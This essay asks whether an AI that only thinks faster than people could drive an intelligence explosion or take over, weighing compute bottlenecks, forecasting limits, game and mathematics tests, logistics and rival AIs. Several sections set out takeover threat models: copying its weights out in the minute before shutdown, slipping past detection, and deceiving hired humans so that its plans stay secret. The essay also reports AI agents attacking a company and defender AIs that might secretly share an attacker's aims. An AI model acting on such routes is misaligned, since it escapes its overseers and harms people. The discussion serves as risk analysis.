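Other writers assume a value for ρ and work out what follows. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. With computing fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would then speed up progress in AI software only about thirtyfold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that, for the whole economy, ρ would have to be below about −2, an elasticity under one third, to prevent a massive rise in output.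 The difference arises largely because the second calculation lets machines take over a large share of all tasks, whereas a mind in the speed-only case contributes only thought.

The formula also leaves out change over time. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* objects that it relates one period's output to the same period's inputs, while an intelligence explosion depends on feedback from one period to the next. A mind that could only double its output this year might use the extra discoveries to get more from the same equipment next year.

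Newer models have not settled this question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, data and several kinds of computing among the things that could slow AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental computing out of its model but says it could be a strong complement to research labour, meaning that adding one does little without adding the other.

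### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most careful case that abundant thinking would transform technology despite slow experiments. They expect AI to bring a century of progress in less than a decade, starting soon after AI systems can together match the world's human researchers.

One model makes the growth rate of technology proportional to S^0.75 × A^(−2.4), where S is total research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The exponent 0.75 reflects researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent −2.4 reflects each advance making the next one harder, because people usually find the easy ideas first. Research effort must rise about 21.5-fold for technology to grow at ten times the normal pace, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. To keep up that pace for ten years, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

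MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will supply far more than that. Even if training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, they expect research effort to increase ten-million-fold over the decade, enough for more than three hundred years of progress. To account for physical work and equipment, they follow American data on research spending and give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. The initial jump in research effort then has to be 3.7 times larger than before, which is a small factor compared with the ten-million-fold increase they expect.

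That reassuring result comes from their formula's assumption that the elasticity is 1. The table below shows how many years' worth of normal progress would happen in ten years if every researcher on Earth suddenly thought faster. It keeps the formula's other numbers and holds the world's laboratories and factories at their present size.

| Elasticity | All researchers think 1,000,000× faster | All researchers think 1,000,000,000× faster |
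|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 years | 18 years |
| 0.8 | 77 years | 82 years |
| 1 | 200 years | 320 years |

The highest of these elasticities easily yields the century of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. An elasticity of 0.8 yields almost a century, and 0.5 yields less than a fifth of one.

They give several reasons to think physical limits won't slow progress too much. Overall progress is an average across fields, so it could be fast even if medicine lagged behind mathematics and computer science. With so much thinking available, it would be worth spending millions of years of it on designing one excellent experiment. People could move into laboratory work under the direction of AI scientists, and robots could take over later. These are good reasons to expect rapid progress for the world as a whole. But a leap forward in mathematics won't help a hostile AI whose plan depends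 on a new microbe, and the AI may have to hide its experiments from the people who run the laboratories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also test a less favourable model in a footnote. In it, AI researchers first finish the work they can divide among themselves, then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must happen in order. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They write that with this model, "the case no longer seems clear". Overall, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

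A single fast mind would add less to the world's thinking than its speedup suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of human researchers at roughly ten million. A million-fold mind that never sleeps does as much thinking as 4.2 million people working forty hours a week, so it would increase the world's research effort by about 40%. A billion-fold mind would multiply it by about 420. Either mind could concentrate on a few problems and avoid duplicating its own work, which is a big advantage over millions of scattered researchers, although those researchers already have laboratories.

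Factories would also have to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict an "industrial explosion" once robots can build more robots and the factories to make them, but they expect people to help build the first sophisticated ones. Manufacturers also learn by manufacturing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. On average, the price fell by roughly a quarter each time capacity doubled. A fast mind might work out some of those savings in advance, but nobody knows how many required experience of making panels.

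### How has AI changed the pace of work so far?

Today's AI coding tools are a modest test of what happens when one part of a job speeds up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that these tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Programmers still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use it.

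If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding accounts for roughly 36 per cent of the work behind a release. Even instantaneous coding would then make releases only 56 per cent more frequent. This is only an illustration, because a programmer can produce more activity without working any faster, and companies may reorganise as they get used to the tools.

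Anthropic has reported something similar in its own work. Its AI made one piece of training code run 52 times faster, but the company did not find that its research as a whole had sustained twice its earlier pace. To double the pace of research, a 52-fold speedup would have to apply to about 51 per cent of the time the research takes, and a single piece of code accounts for much less than that.

Some software projects face far fewer outside delays. One example is rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in another programming language. The programmer can use the old version to see what the new one should do, and a large set of automatic tests to check whether it does. The work doesn't require studying a market or growing cells, and the programmer can correct most mistakes as soon as a test fails. On a task like this, faster thinking should produce faster results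 until the time needed to run the tests becomes the main limit.

Laboratory work is at the other extreme. In a randomised trial in summer 2025, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Half could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. The main measure was completing the central steps of the process, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent.

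Only nine people completed the central steps, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025 and didn't test a fast mind directing skilled technicians, who would make fewer mistakes than beginners. But the novices with AI could get an answer to almost any question within seconds, and most of them still couldn't get the whole procedure to work.

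## Can extra thinking time make up for weaker thinking?

A fast mind still has to wait for slow computers, cells and people. It could also have all the evidence it needs and never find the answer. Some writers on AI think no amount of extra time would help such a mind. Others reply that a human mind with enough time and paper could work out anything that any mind can.

### Fast dogs and patient chimpanzees

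Vinge imagined a sped-up dog and suspected that even a thousand years of life would give it no human insight. At a million-fold speedup, those years would pass in under nine hours. In a popular variant, the prediction is that a chimpanzee with a million years to think would never come up with the theory of relativity. At the same speedup, that would take one calendar year.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more intelligent than worms, though nobody can say exactly what makes the difference. The physical difference may be small. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, according to Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. If only the amount of computation mattered, a chimpanzee thinking four times faster would match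 a person, which nobody expects.

These examples make it very plausible that speed cannot make up for some differences in how well minds think. But in the speed-only case, the AI already thinks as well as an able human, and so do the people it would have to defeat. It would need better thinking only if a takeover required an idea that no human could ever have.

The history of relativity suggests that many ideas are within human reach long before anyone has them. Our species existed for about 300,000 years before Einstein, with much the same brain for most of that time. Earlier people lacked the mathematics, instruments and books that a fast AI would start with. But nobody knows which ideas are beyond us, because we can't list thoughts we are unable to have.

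### What a person can do with enough paper

The opposing argument, that extra time can make up for weaker thinking, comes from computer science. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a fixed list of rules. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single "universal" machine could do any calculation that any other Turing machine could, given the right program and enough tape. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, pointed out that a person of normal intelligence could do the machine's job with enough scrap paper, time and patience. If everything a brain does is a calculation, a superintelligence's thoughts are calculations too, and a person could carry them out by following the right program. Bostrom argued that such a person, sped up enough, could be a superintelligence.

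He then described how to do the same with twenty poodles. A trainer teaches them to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, which covers the basic operations of a Turing machine. A very large computer then simulates their brains while they run up and down a virtual tape. Bored dogs make mistakes, but they don't all get bored at once, so the majority decides each step. Any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. With the right program on the tape, he wrote, the dogs would perform "amazing feats of genius".

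The genius in this story comes from the program, since a box of switches could replace the poodles. A person with scrap paper could likewise follow every step without understanding the result. A fast human could therefore run a better mind only after somebody had designed one. Bostrom guessed that a universal recipe for intelligence might be short enough to memorise, perhaps a simple learning rule for a neural network.

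Running the program by hand would take far too long anyway, for the same reason that a fast mind cannot run large simulations in its head. The brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, by the lower of the estimates Hutter cites. If a mind sped up a million times took three subjective seconds per operation, it would need 95 years of external time to work through one second of another mind's thought. A mind sped up a billion times would need five weeks.

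One participant in an online discussion of Bostrom's later book asked whether a quality superintelligence is just a radically faster human. In principle it might be, but a person would have to think about three quadrillion times faster than normal to simulate one human-sized mind by hand at ordinary human pace. That is three million times a billion-fold speedup.

### Notes, slips and blind spots

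Vinge shared Hanson's worry about very long lives. He wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". Notes would let it keep its discoveries, but it could still think about only a few of them at once. Sotala cites research in which people's mental simulations handled about three causes and six steps. He adds that giving an emulated brain more computer memory would not fix this, because working memory may depend on how well the brain separates relevant from irrelevant information.

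A fast mind could partly get around the problem by going through its notes in small groups. Suppose it has 50 relevant facts, and the answer becomes obvious when it considers the right five together. There are about 2.1 million groups of five. At a minute per group, an ordinary person would need four years without sleep, while a mind a million times faster would need two minutes. With 1,000 facts, there are about 8 trillion groups, and the same fast mind would need nearly 16 years. A mind a billion times faster than a person would need six days. Expertise could save more time than this thousandfold increase in speed if it narrowed the 1,000 facts to the 50 that mattered.

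Extra time is very good at removing careless mistakes. A reasoner that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a one in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error. If it does every step three times and takes the majority answer, the chance rises to about 97 per cent.

Combining many attempts works only if their mistakes are independent. If all twenty poodles have learned the same wrong response to a blue light, they will all vote for it every time. A person with a false belief about economics can check an argument a thousand times and repeat the error in every check. Fast thinking therefore makes up for careless mistakes much more reliably than for systematic ones.

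### Six more steps

Many problems involve a sequence of choices, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If there are ten options at each step, looking n steps ahead means considering 10ⁿ possibilities. A million is 10⁶, so a mind that thinks a million times faster can look six steps further in the same time. A billion-fold speedup adds nine steps. In general, the number of extra steps is the logarithm of the speedup divided by the logarithm of the number of options.

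| Options at each step | Extra steps at 1,000,000× | Extra steps at 1,000,000,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 35, roughly as in chess | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 250, roughly as in Go | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Suppose the solution to a problem lies 30 steps away, with ten options at each step, and a mind checks one sequence of steps per subjective second. Even running a billion times faster than a person, it would need about 32 trillion years to check them all. If its judgment were good enough to rule out eight of the ten options at every step, only about a billion sequences would remain. Checking those would take 34 years at human speed, 18 minutes at a million times that speed, and about a second at a billion times.

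Speed is thus nearly useless in the first case and an overwhelming advantage in the second. The speed-only mind has an able human's judgment, so its chance of solving a problem depends on how well human judgment can narrow down the possible solutions, which varies greatly between fields.

Speed can sometimes make up for weaker judgment. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while he examined perhaps three. Kasparov understood the game far better, but being tens of millions of times faster was just enough for Deep Blue to win the match. Chess suited the computer because the rules are exact, both players can see the whole board, and a program can try out a move without making it.

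### Thinking longer about the same evidence

According to Hutter, if a mind and its surroundings both run a million times faster, the mind notices no change, because it still receives the same amount of information for each thought. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to reflect on each observation and should make better decisions, but from its point of view, new information arrives a million times more slowly. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information, though he says this is much less clear than the limit on how much information a slow mind can use.

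He also points out that more computing power helps a mind only if its methods use it well. With unlimited computing power, some AI programs find the best possible answer to a simple search or planning problem. On harder problems that involve learning, others stop improving before they reach the best answer, however long they run.

Some tasks have a ceiling that humans already reach. A careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no mind, however fast or clever, could do better than draw against them. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody can compute it, so players can still improve. Hutter describes a theoretical measure that scores every mind between zero and one for how well it achieves goals across all possible environments. He thinks people are probably well below the top, but he can't rule out that we are near it. If we are, there would be less to gain from quality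 superintelligence, and minds would differ mainly in speed and in what they know. Speed would then account for more of any advantage an AI had over people, but that advantage might be smaller. Hutter also notes that a tiny difference can decide a close contest, such as a sprint.

According to Sotala, experts develop accurate mental pictures of their field by practising and finding out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess players get quick, clear feedback and become very good. Intelligence analysts and stockbrokers often don't, because every case is different or the outcome depends on chance. One survey of research listed both professions among those where experience brings little skill. A fast mind that wanted to manipulate governments would have the same problem as intelligence analysts. It could spend a century of thinking time on each forecast and still have to wait months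 to learn whether it was right.

Events further in the future are also harder to predict. If small errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and thinking faster would not make the existing measurements more accurate.

Careful thought does help within these limits. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament in which volunteers predicted events such as missile launches and changes of government. Researchers scored them on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0 is perfect and someone who always answered 50 per cent would get 0.5. In the first year, the best volunteers scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the best scored 0.07, and their forecasts for 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's for 100 days ahead. Most of the best forecasters had no special knowledge of the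 subjects. They broke questions into parts, looked for evidence on each part and kept revising their forecasts. This is slow work for people, but a fast mind could do it for every question at once.

Even the tournament's best method of combining forecasts gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 per cent in 86 per cent of cases. If a plan relied on three independent judgments of that quality, all three would be right about 64 per cent of the time, which is well short of 95 per cent. A fast mind might do better than the volunteers, and it could change its plan when a judgment proved wrong.

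Sotala himself concludes that these limits would not hold AI back much. Chess players learn without playing by guessing the next move in published games and checking their guesses. An AI could similarly learn from videos, forums and emails by predicting what people said next. He thinks takeovers within days or weeks remain plausible. However, much of his case rests on larger working memory, several streams of attention and the ability to learn from fewer examples, which are improvements in quality rather than speed. Of these advantages, an AI that was only faster would have just the ability to study old records quickly. He also accepts that no AI could plan for every possibility, and expects it to win by adapting faster than its opponents as events unfold.

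### A slow player in StarCraft II

In late 2024 a forum contributor tested what happens when a fairly capable player reacts too slowly. He used StarCraft II, a computer game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight with armies without taking turns. Other researchers had built a version that describes the game in text so language models can play. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, read a summary of the game, assessed the enemy's strategy and listed actions for the program to carry out in order.

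Each decision took the model about 6.2 seconds on average. The contributor added delays without changing the model, so it was equally intelligent at every setting. Its opponent was the easiest of the game's built-in computer players, which follows simple rules. He ran ten games at each setting.

| Added delay | Time per decision | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 |
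| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 |

Ten games are too few to measure any one of these rates well. Seven wins out of ten could come from a true rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent. The overall decline is still clear. Doubling the time per decision made no visible difference, but when the time rose from 25 to 31 seconds, the model went from winning most games to losing nearly all of them.

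Time pressure had an even clearer effect in an earlier comparison. GPT-3.5 won about half its games against a much harder built-in opponent when the game paused for its decisions, but none when the game kept running.

One of the lost games casts some doubt on the contributor's view that the slowed model still made the right decisions at each step and lost only because they came too late. Nearly fourteen minutes in, the model had 12,120 unspent minerals and only 32 workers for an army. It correctly wrote that it needed more buildings and soldiers, but a good human player limited to one set of orders every 30 seconds might have spent the minerals earlier.

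In a conflict with a fast mind, people would be the slow side, and their disadvantage would depend on how long they took to decide compared with how quickly the situation changed. In a fourteen-minute game, 31 seconds is nearly 4 per cent of the total time. The same share of a year-long campaign would be about two weeks. People can usually make a decision faster than that in a war, but in a computer attack that is over in a minute, the same share would be about two seconds, which is too short for them.

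We can learn much less from StarCraft about research or invention. Both players start with a working base and workers who obey at once, and the game's designers have already invented every weapon. The experiment also slowed one side down until it could no longer respond, which is different from speeding up a player who already responds in time. Once a player can give orders as quickly as its units can carry them out, further speed gives it more time to plan but doesn't make the units move faster.

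### How much does longer thinking help in mathematics?

Mathematics is a better test of invention by thought alone, because a mathematician needs no laboratory. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. For a test by Epoch AI, he picked 68 unsolved ones that he considered important and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each problem. An attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours, and the model had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

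GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets, which raised the total cost about elevenfold, from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. With these extra attempts, Astra solved five problems in all.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Time taken |
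|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 | 5–19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 | 8–17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Because of a pricing error, the researchers accidentally tested longer thinking. They didn't yet know what Astra would cost and assumed about half the real price, so failed attempts used $545–572 of computing, nearly double the intended budget. The extra computing produced one more solution, to problem 1, which they left out of the official score.

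Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. The problem is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them must have a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so does any longer list made by doubling. Erdős guessed that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

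Astra's faster solution took 27 hours. Even if it thought a hundred times faster than a person, that would equal 2,700 hours of human thinking, or about 16 months of full-time work. Mathematicians have surely spent longer than that on the problem since 1931, so Astra's success was probably due in part to broad knowledge or an unusual approach, as well as the amount of thinking it did. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

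Spending more did not help with most of the set. Astra made 172 further attempts at 56 other problems, two to five on each, and solved none. Some of those failures may have come from having to write the proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

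By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. That release doesn't show whether better thinking or longer thinking made the difference, because OpenAI used a different model and did not work within the benchmark's fixed budget.

An AI model's new result may come from more searching rather than greater ability. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an unreleased model had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that nobody had checked whether older models could do it. A mathematician had already got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. After Astra solved ten open problems that summer, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra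 Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quoted a similar report that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable could prove one of the ten results. These cases suggest that a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one, although people who know that a problem has been solved also know where to direct the model.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own research, compares quality and spending more directly. In October, five systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra but does much more computing on each problem, solved nine for $1,888. A third system used Kimi K3, a weaker model that anyone can download. That system cost about $2,000 to run, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

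Spending 52 times as much with a good model therefore brought two more solutions, while spending slightly more with a weaker one brought none. In the previous round, ProofCouncil had needed $3,200 to solve seven problems. Astra alone now solved the same number for about a ninetieth of that. The two rounds used different problems, and ten problems is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that a modest improvement in a model can help as much as a great deal of extra computing.

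People may gain more from extra time than AI systems do, at least on some tasks. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared models with human experts on seven research tasks in machine learning. With two hours for each task, the best AI systems scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best AI systems. Those models are now badly out of date, so the point at which people overtake AI has probably moved. But the study shows that a lead can disappear when both sides get more time, because some minds use extra time better than others.

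### Trying again

None of these tests comes close to a million-fold increase. A million times the Erdős budget would be $300 million per problem. We can't tell from the results so far whether spending that much would solve six of the 68 or nearly all of them.

Repeated attempts could help a great deal if each has some chance of success. Astra solved problem 548 once in three attempts. If its chance is one in three, ten attempts would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. Astra failed on the 56 other problems, but it may still have a small chance of solving them. If every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, there would still be about an 18 per cent chance of Astra solving none of them in 172 attempts, and 300 attempts at each problem would solve about 95 per cent of them. At 20 subjective hours per attempt, a mind running a million times faster could do the thinking for 300 attempts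 in 22 seconds, although the computer that checks its proofs would take longer. More attempts won't help if a problem needs an idea that the mind cannot have.

Repetition works so well here because Lean can pick out the one correct proof among 299 failures. Tests can check computer code in a similar way, and an attacker with a copy of a computer system can check ways of breaking into it by trying them on the copy. No program can check a plan to take over a country like this. A fast mind could write 300 plans in those 22 seconds, but it would have to choose between them using the same judgment that produced them.

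## Would a fast mind beat opponents who have power stations, armies and fast AI of their own?

A plan to take over a country has to work against people who are trying to stop it. At the start, those people have the world's power stations, chip factories, banks and armies, and even the computer the fast mind runs on belongs to somebody else.

That machine would need technicians, suppliers and people to run the grid. A million-fold mind might use between 20 and 700 megawatts, as much as roughly 17,000 to 600,000 American homes. Such demand would attract attention in most places, though perhaps not inside a large AI data centre. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. If a machine with as much silicon as 310,000 H100s failed at the same rate, it would have a fault about every ten minutes.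 The hardware would seem very reliable to the mind, which would experience those ten minutes as 19 years, but somebody would have to deal with more than 50,000 faults a year. Spare circuits and good software could postpone many of the repairs.

### Reaching the off switch

If a technician needs one minute to cut the power, a mind running a million times faster than a human's has the equivalent of 1.9 years to think, but still only a minute to send data out. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry 750 gigabytes in that time, which is less than half a per cent of a mind that fills 200 terabytes, but most of a language model with 405 billion parameters. Whatever escaped would run only as fast as the computers that received it.

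An AI that planned ahead would leave long before anyone tried to switch it off, so the time people take to notice matters more than the time they take to act. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

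Those agents were nowhere near a million times faster than people. For a mind that was, the nine days from the start of the attack to OpenAI's discovery would last 24,600 years. In those nine days, the same link could send all 200 terabytes almost fifty times. Nine days is long enough for an attack on computers but only a tenth of the time a batch of advanced chips spends in the factory. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the American research institute RAND, calls such risks "increasingly plausible" and lists detection and early warning among the unsolved problems.

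Once people know where the machine is, an army can destroy it within hours, however fast it thinks. The AI's best protection would be copies of itself elsewhere, or weapons or hostages that made the army hesitate, and it would need to have these in place before anyone found it.

### Supplies

In late August 1944, General George Patton's army ran out of petrol near the River Meuse after crossing most of France. The Allies had petrol hundreds of kilometres behind him, but not enough lorries to bring it forward. A fast mind could have foreseen the shortage weeks earlier and planned better routes, but it could not have made the lorries themselves any faster.

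In a forum discussion about AI takeover, one critic argued that much of the fear of a sudden takeover assumes a superintelligence could easily solve supply problems like Patton's. Molecular nanotechnology might make that possible, because an army could use it to make what it needed from local materials. The critic thought that such technology, if possible, would take at least a year of experiments to develop. Until then, an AI would have to get chips and robots through ordinary supply chains, and people would have time to catch it.

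The supply problem gets worse if the AI attacks everyone at once. Nobody would be left to run the power stations, so the critic expected the grid to fail within days and the AI to lose power within two weeks. An AI that killed its workforce would probably destroy itself. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this a classic counterargument and rejects it. He believes that, after very little preparation, AIs could wipe out humanity and then rebuild until they were running the world. He finds this especially plausible if the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, which he expects.

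A participant in the forum discussion described how such a recovery might begin after everyone has died. One AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann remains, on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each set runs another copy. Solar panels last about 30 years, so the growing population has decades to learn to make chips. It could use a method much slower than today's that needs far simpler machines. The critic still thought AIs without an automated economy would be unable to keep making robots for at least 300 years.

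Neither of them has good evidence for these figures, but the survivor in this story can succeed without thinking fast, because its equipment is durable and nobody is left to interfere. A mind a million times faster than a human's would find the same situation much harder, and would have to slow down to survive. Even if it were as energy-efficient as the brain, it would need 50,000 panels of 400 watts each in full sunshine, and about five times as many, with batteries, to run day and night.

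Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to keep the existing economy running until it no longer needs us, which would avoid an economic collapse. Until then, people would still control the power supply.

### Hired, persuaded or deceived

The usual reply to the logistics objection is that an AI can get people to do its physical work. The participant who imagined the lone survivor thought a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of money within days or weeks, then hire, bribe, persuade, threaten or trick people all over the world. He pointed out that Joseph Stalin became a dictator without superhuman intelligence or charisma.

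Stalin's career shows that one mind can take over armies by controlling the people who command them. But it took him about seven years after becoming General Secretary of the Communist Party in 1922 to defeat his main rivals. The logistics critic answered that Stalin had been willing to wait, and had used a powerful office to make and break alliances. Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army and whom many contemporaries considered more brilliant, lost to him. A mind a million times faster could have prepared better for every meeting, but it would have experienced those seven years as seven million.

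Money has practical limits too. The commenter who imagined millions of copies of himself on stolen computers planned to hide his earnings in many small bank accounts under false names. His opponents said he could buy a million cheap computers that way, but not a billion-dollar satellite, and that each new false identity made discovery more likely. He replied that anonymous companies could make the large purchases. A fast mind could do the paperwork quickly, but banks would still process payments at their usual pace.

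People can also refuse. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the person who decided which changes went into a piece of software refused harmful code. An AI could write a new version in moments, but that person would still read it at human speed, and probably with more suspicion. We can learn little from one refusal about how often people would agree.

A secret gets harder to keep as more people help. Suppose an AI employs 100 people for six months, and each has a 1 per cent chance every month of going to the police. The chance that nobody does is about one in 400. If the helpers think they are doing ordinary work, the monthly risk might be only 0.01 per cent each, and the chance of keeping the secret would rise to 94 per cent. An AI would therefore do better to deceive people than to bribe them, if its plan can be split into jobs that look innocent. Speed would help it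 invent the jobs and cover stories, and answer awkward questions without hesitation.

### A rival that starts one day later

So far the opponents have been people thinking at ordinary speed. If one organisation can build a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, another may soon do the same, or the first may switch on a second copy to watch the original.

A copy that starts one day later stays 2,700 subjective years behind. An hour after it starts, it has done only 4 per cent as much thinking as the leader, but after a month it has done 97 per cent as much. By then both minds have been thinking for about 80,000 subjective years, and the leader's extra 2,700 may have added little.

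The follower stays only one day behind in anything that the outside world limits. If both order chips that take three months to make, the leader's arrive one day earlier. If both need a vote in parliament, they wait for the same one.

The leader's opportunity is therefore limited to what it can finish in a day. It might break into the follower's computers before the follower's owners switch it on, or persuade them not to. Both are serious possibilities because neither needs a factory. But both require the leader to be ready to act on its first day, to know about the follower and to find a way in.

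A faster follower can quickly cancel a head start. If the leader starts a day earlier but the follower thinks ten times faster, the follower will have done as much thinking as the leader two hours and forty minutes after starting.

People who rely on a fast AI for defence would want to approve its decisions, which would cause delays that an attacker doesn't face. In the minute an approval might take, each machine could do 1.9 years of human thinking. A defending AI that needed approval for every move would be as slow as its supervisors. They could give it permission in advance to do limited things, such as disconnecting a server, but wider permission would require more trust. If the defending AI secretly shared the attacker's aims, its speed wouldn't help its supervisors.

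If the defenders have trustworthy AI that thinks as fast as the attacker, neither side gains from its speed. The attacker may still have the advantage of surprise, but the defenders still have the power stations.

### Can one project outrun the rest?

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of their blog posts from late 2008 and some later material, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI project could leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky expected a sudden local jump, which both men called "foom". Hanson expected a gradual process, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes as each invention leading to the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

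Yudkowsky imagines a country that becomes the first to run human researchers as computer programs, only one day ahead of the others. Within an hour, the researchers upgrade themselves to a hundred thousand times human speed. An hour later they reach a million times, and then they start work on improving their intelligence. The country could publish its methods so that everyone could keep up, but it would have to trust that no partner was secretly running ten times faster.

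The scenario assumes that advanced nanotechnology already exists, so the researchers can make new computers almost as soon as they have designed them. This technology is why a one-day lead matters so much. If two sides have self-copying factories and one starts a day earlier, its advantage depends on how quickly the factories double in number.

| Doubling time | Size of a one-day lead |
|---|---|
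| 1 hour | 17 million times as many factories |
| 1 day | Twice as many |
| 1 month | 2.3 per cent more |
| 1 year | 0.2 per cent more |

Thinking speed doesn't appear in this calculation, so a slow thinker whose factories doubled every hour would have the same overwhelming lead. If the factories doubled every year instead, even a mind a million times faster than a human's would have almost no lead.

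Hanson found this speed of growth the hardest part of Yudkowsky's position to believe. He wrote that the key issues came from a timescale "so much shorter than team lead times and reaction times". His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools, and he understood the future of computing years before most people. But his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

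Engelbart's team thought at human speed, so a fast mind might come up with many of the small insights itself. But some of those insights came from watching customers use the product, and a fast mind would still have to wait for customers to use it.

Hanson also accused futurists of exaggerating how independent a future group could be. Modern workers, factories and countries all rely on supplies from elsewhere, and he expected small isolated groups to remain much less capable than groups that trade. Yudkowsky answered that people have an enormous incentive to automate a process they need to repeat trillions of times. But he thought it "extremely plausible" that automation would increase gradually, with human operators handling larger and larger systems before some of the operators were replaced. If so, there would be a period when fast minds existed but still needed people.

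Another reason Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead was that AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that none could use another's knowledge or improvements. An AI could therefore improve its own code far more easily than it could sell the improvement to a competitor, so its gains would stay with it. Sharing with people would be even harder. He wrote that if good thinkers ran close to computer speed, none would spend a subjective year explaining an idea to a human who could barely understand it.

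This argument is much weaker against a copy, because a copy has the same design and could use the leader's improvements directly if it obtained them. Hanson listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together. He also asked whether fast brain emulations might find it easier to monitor and manage a self-improving AI. If so, people would have allies who could follow events at the AI's pace.

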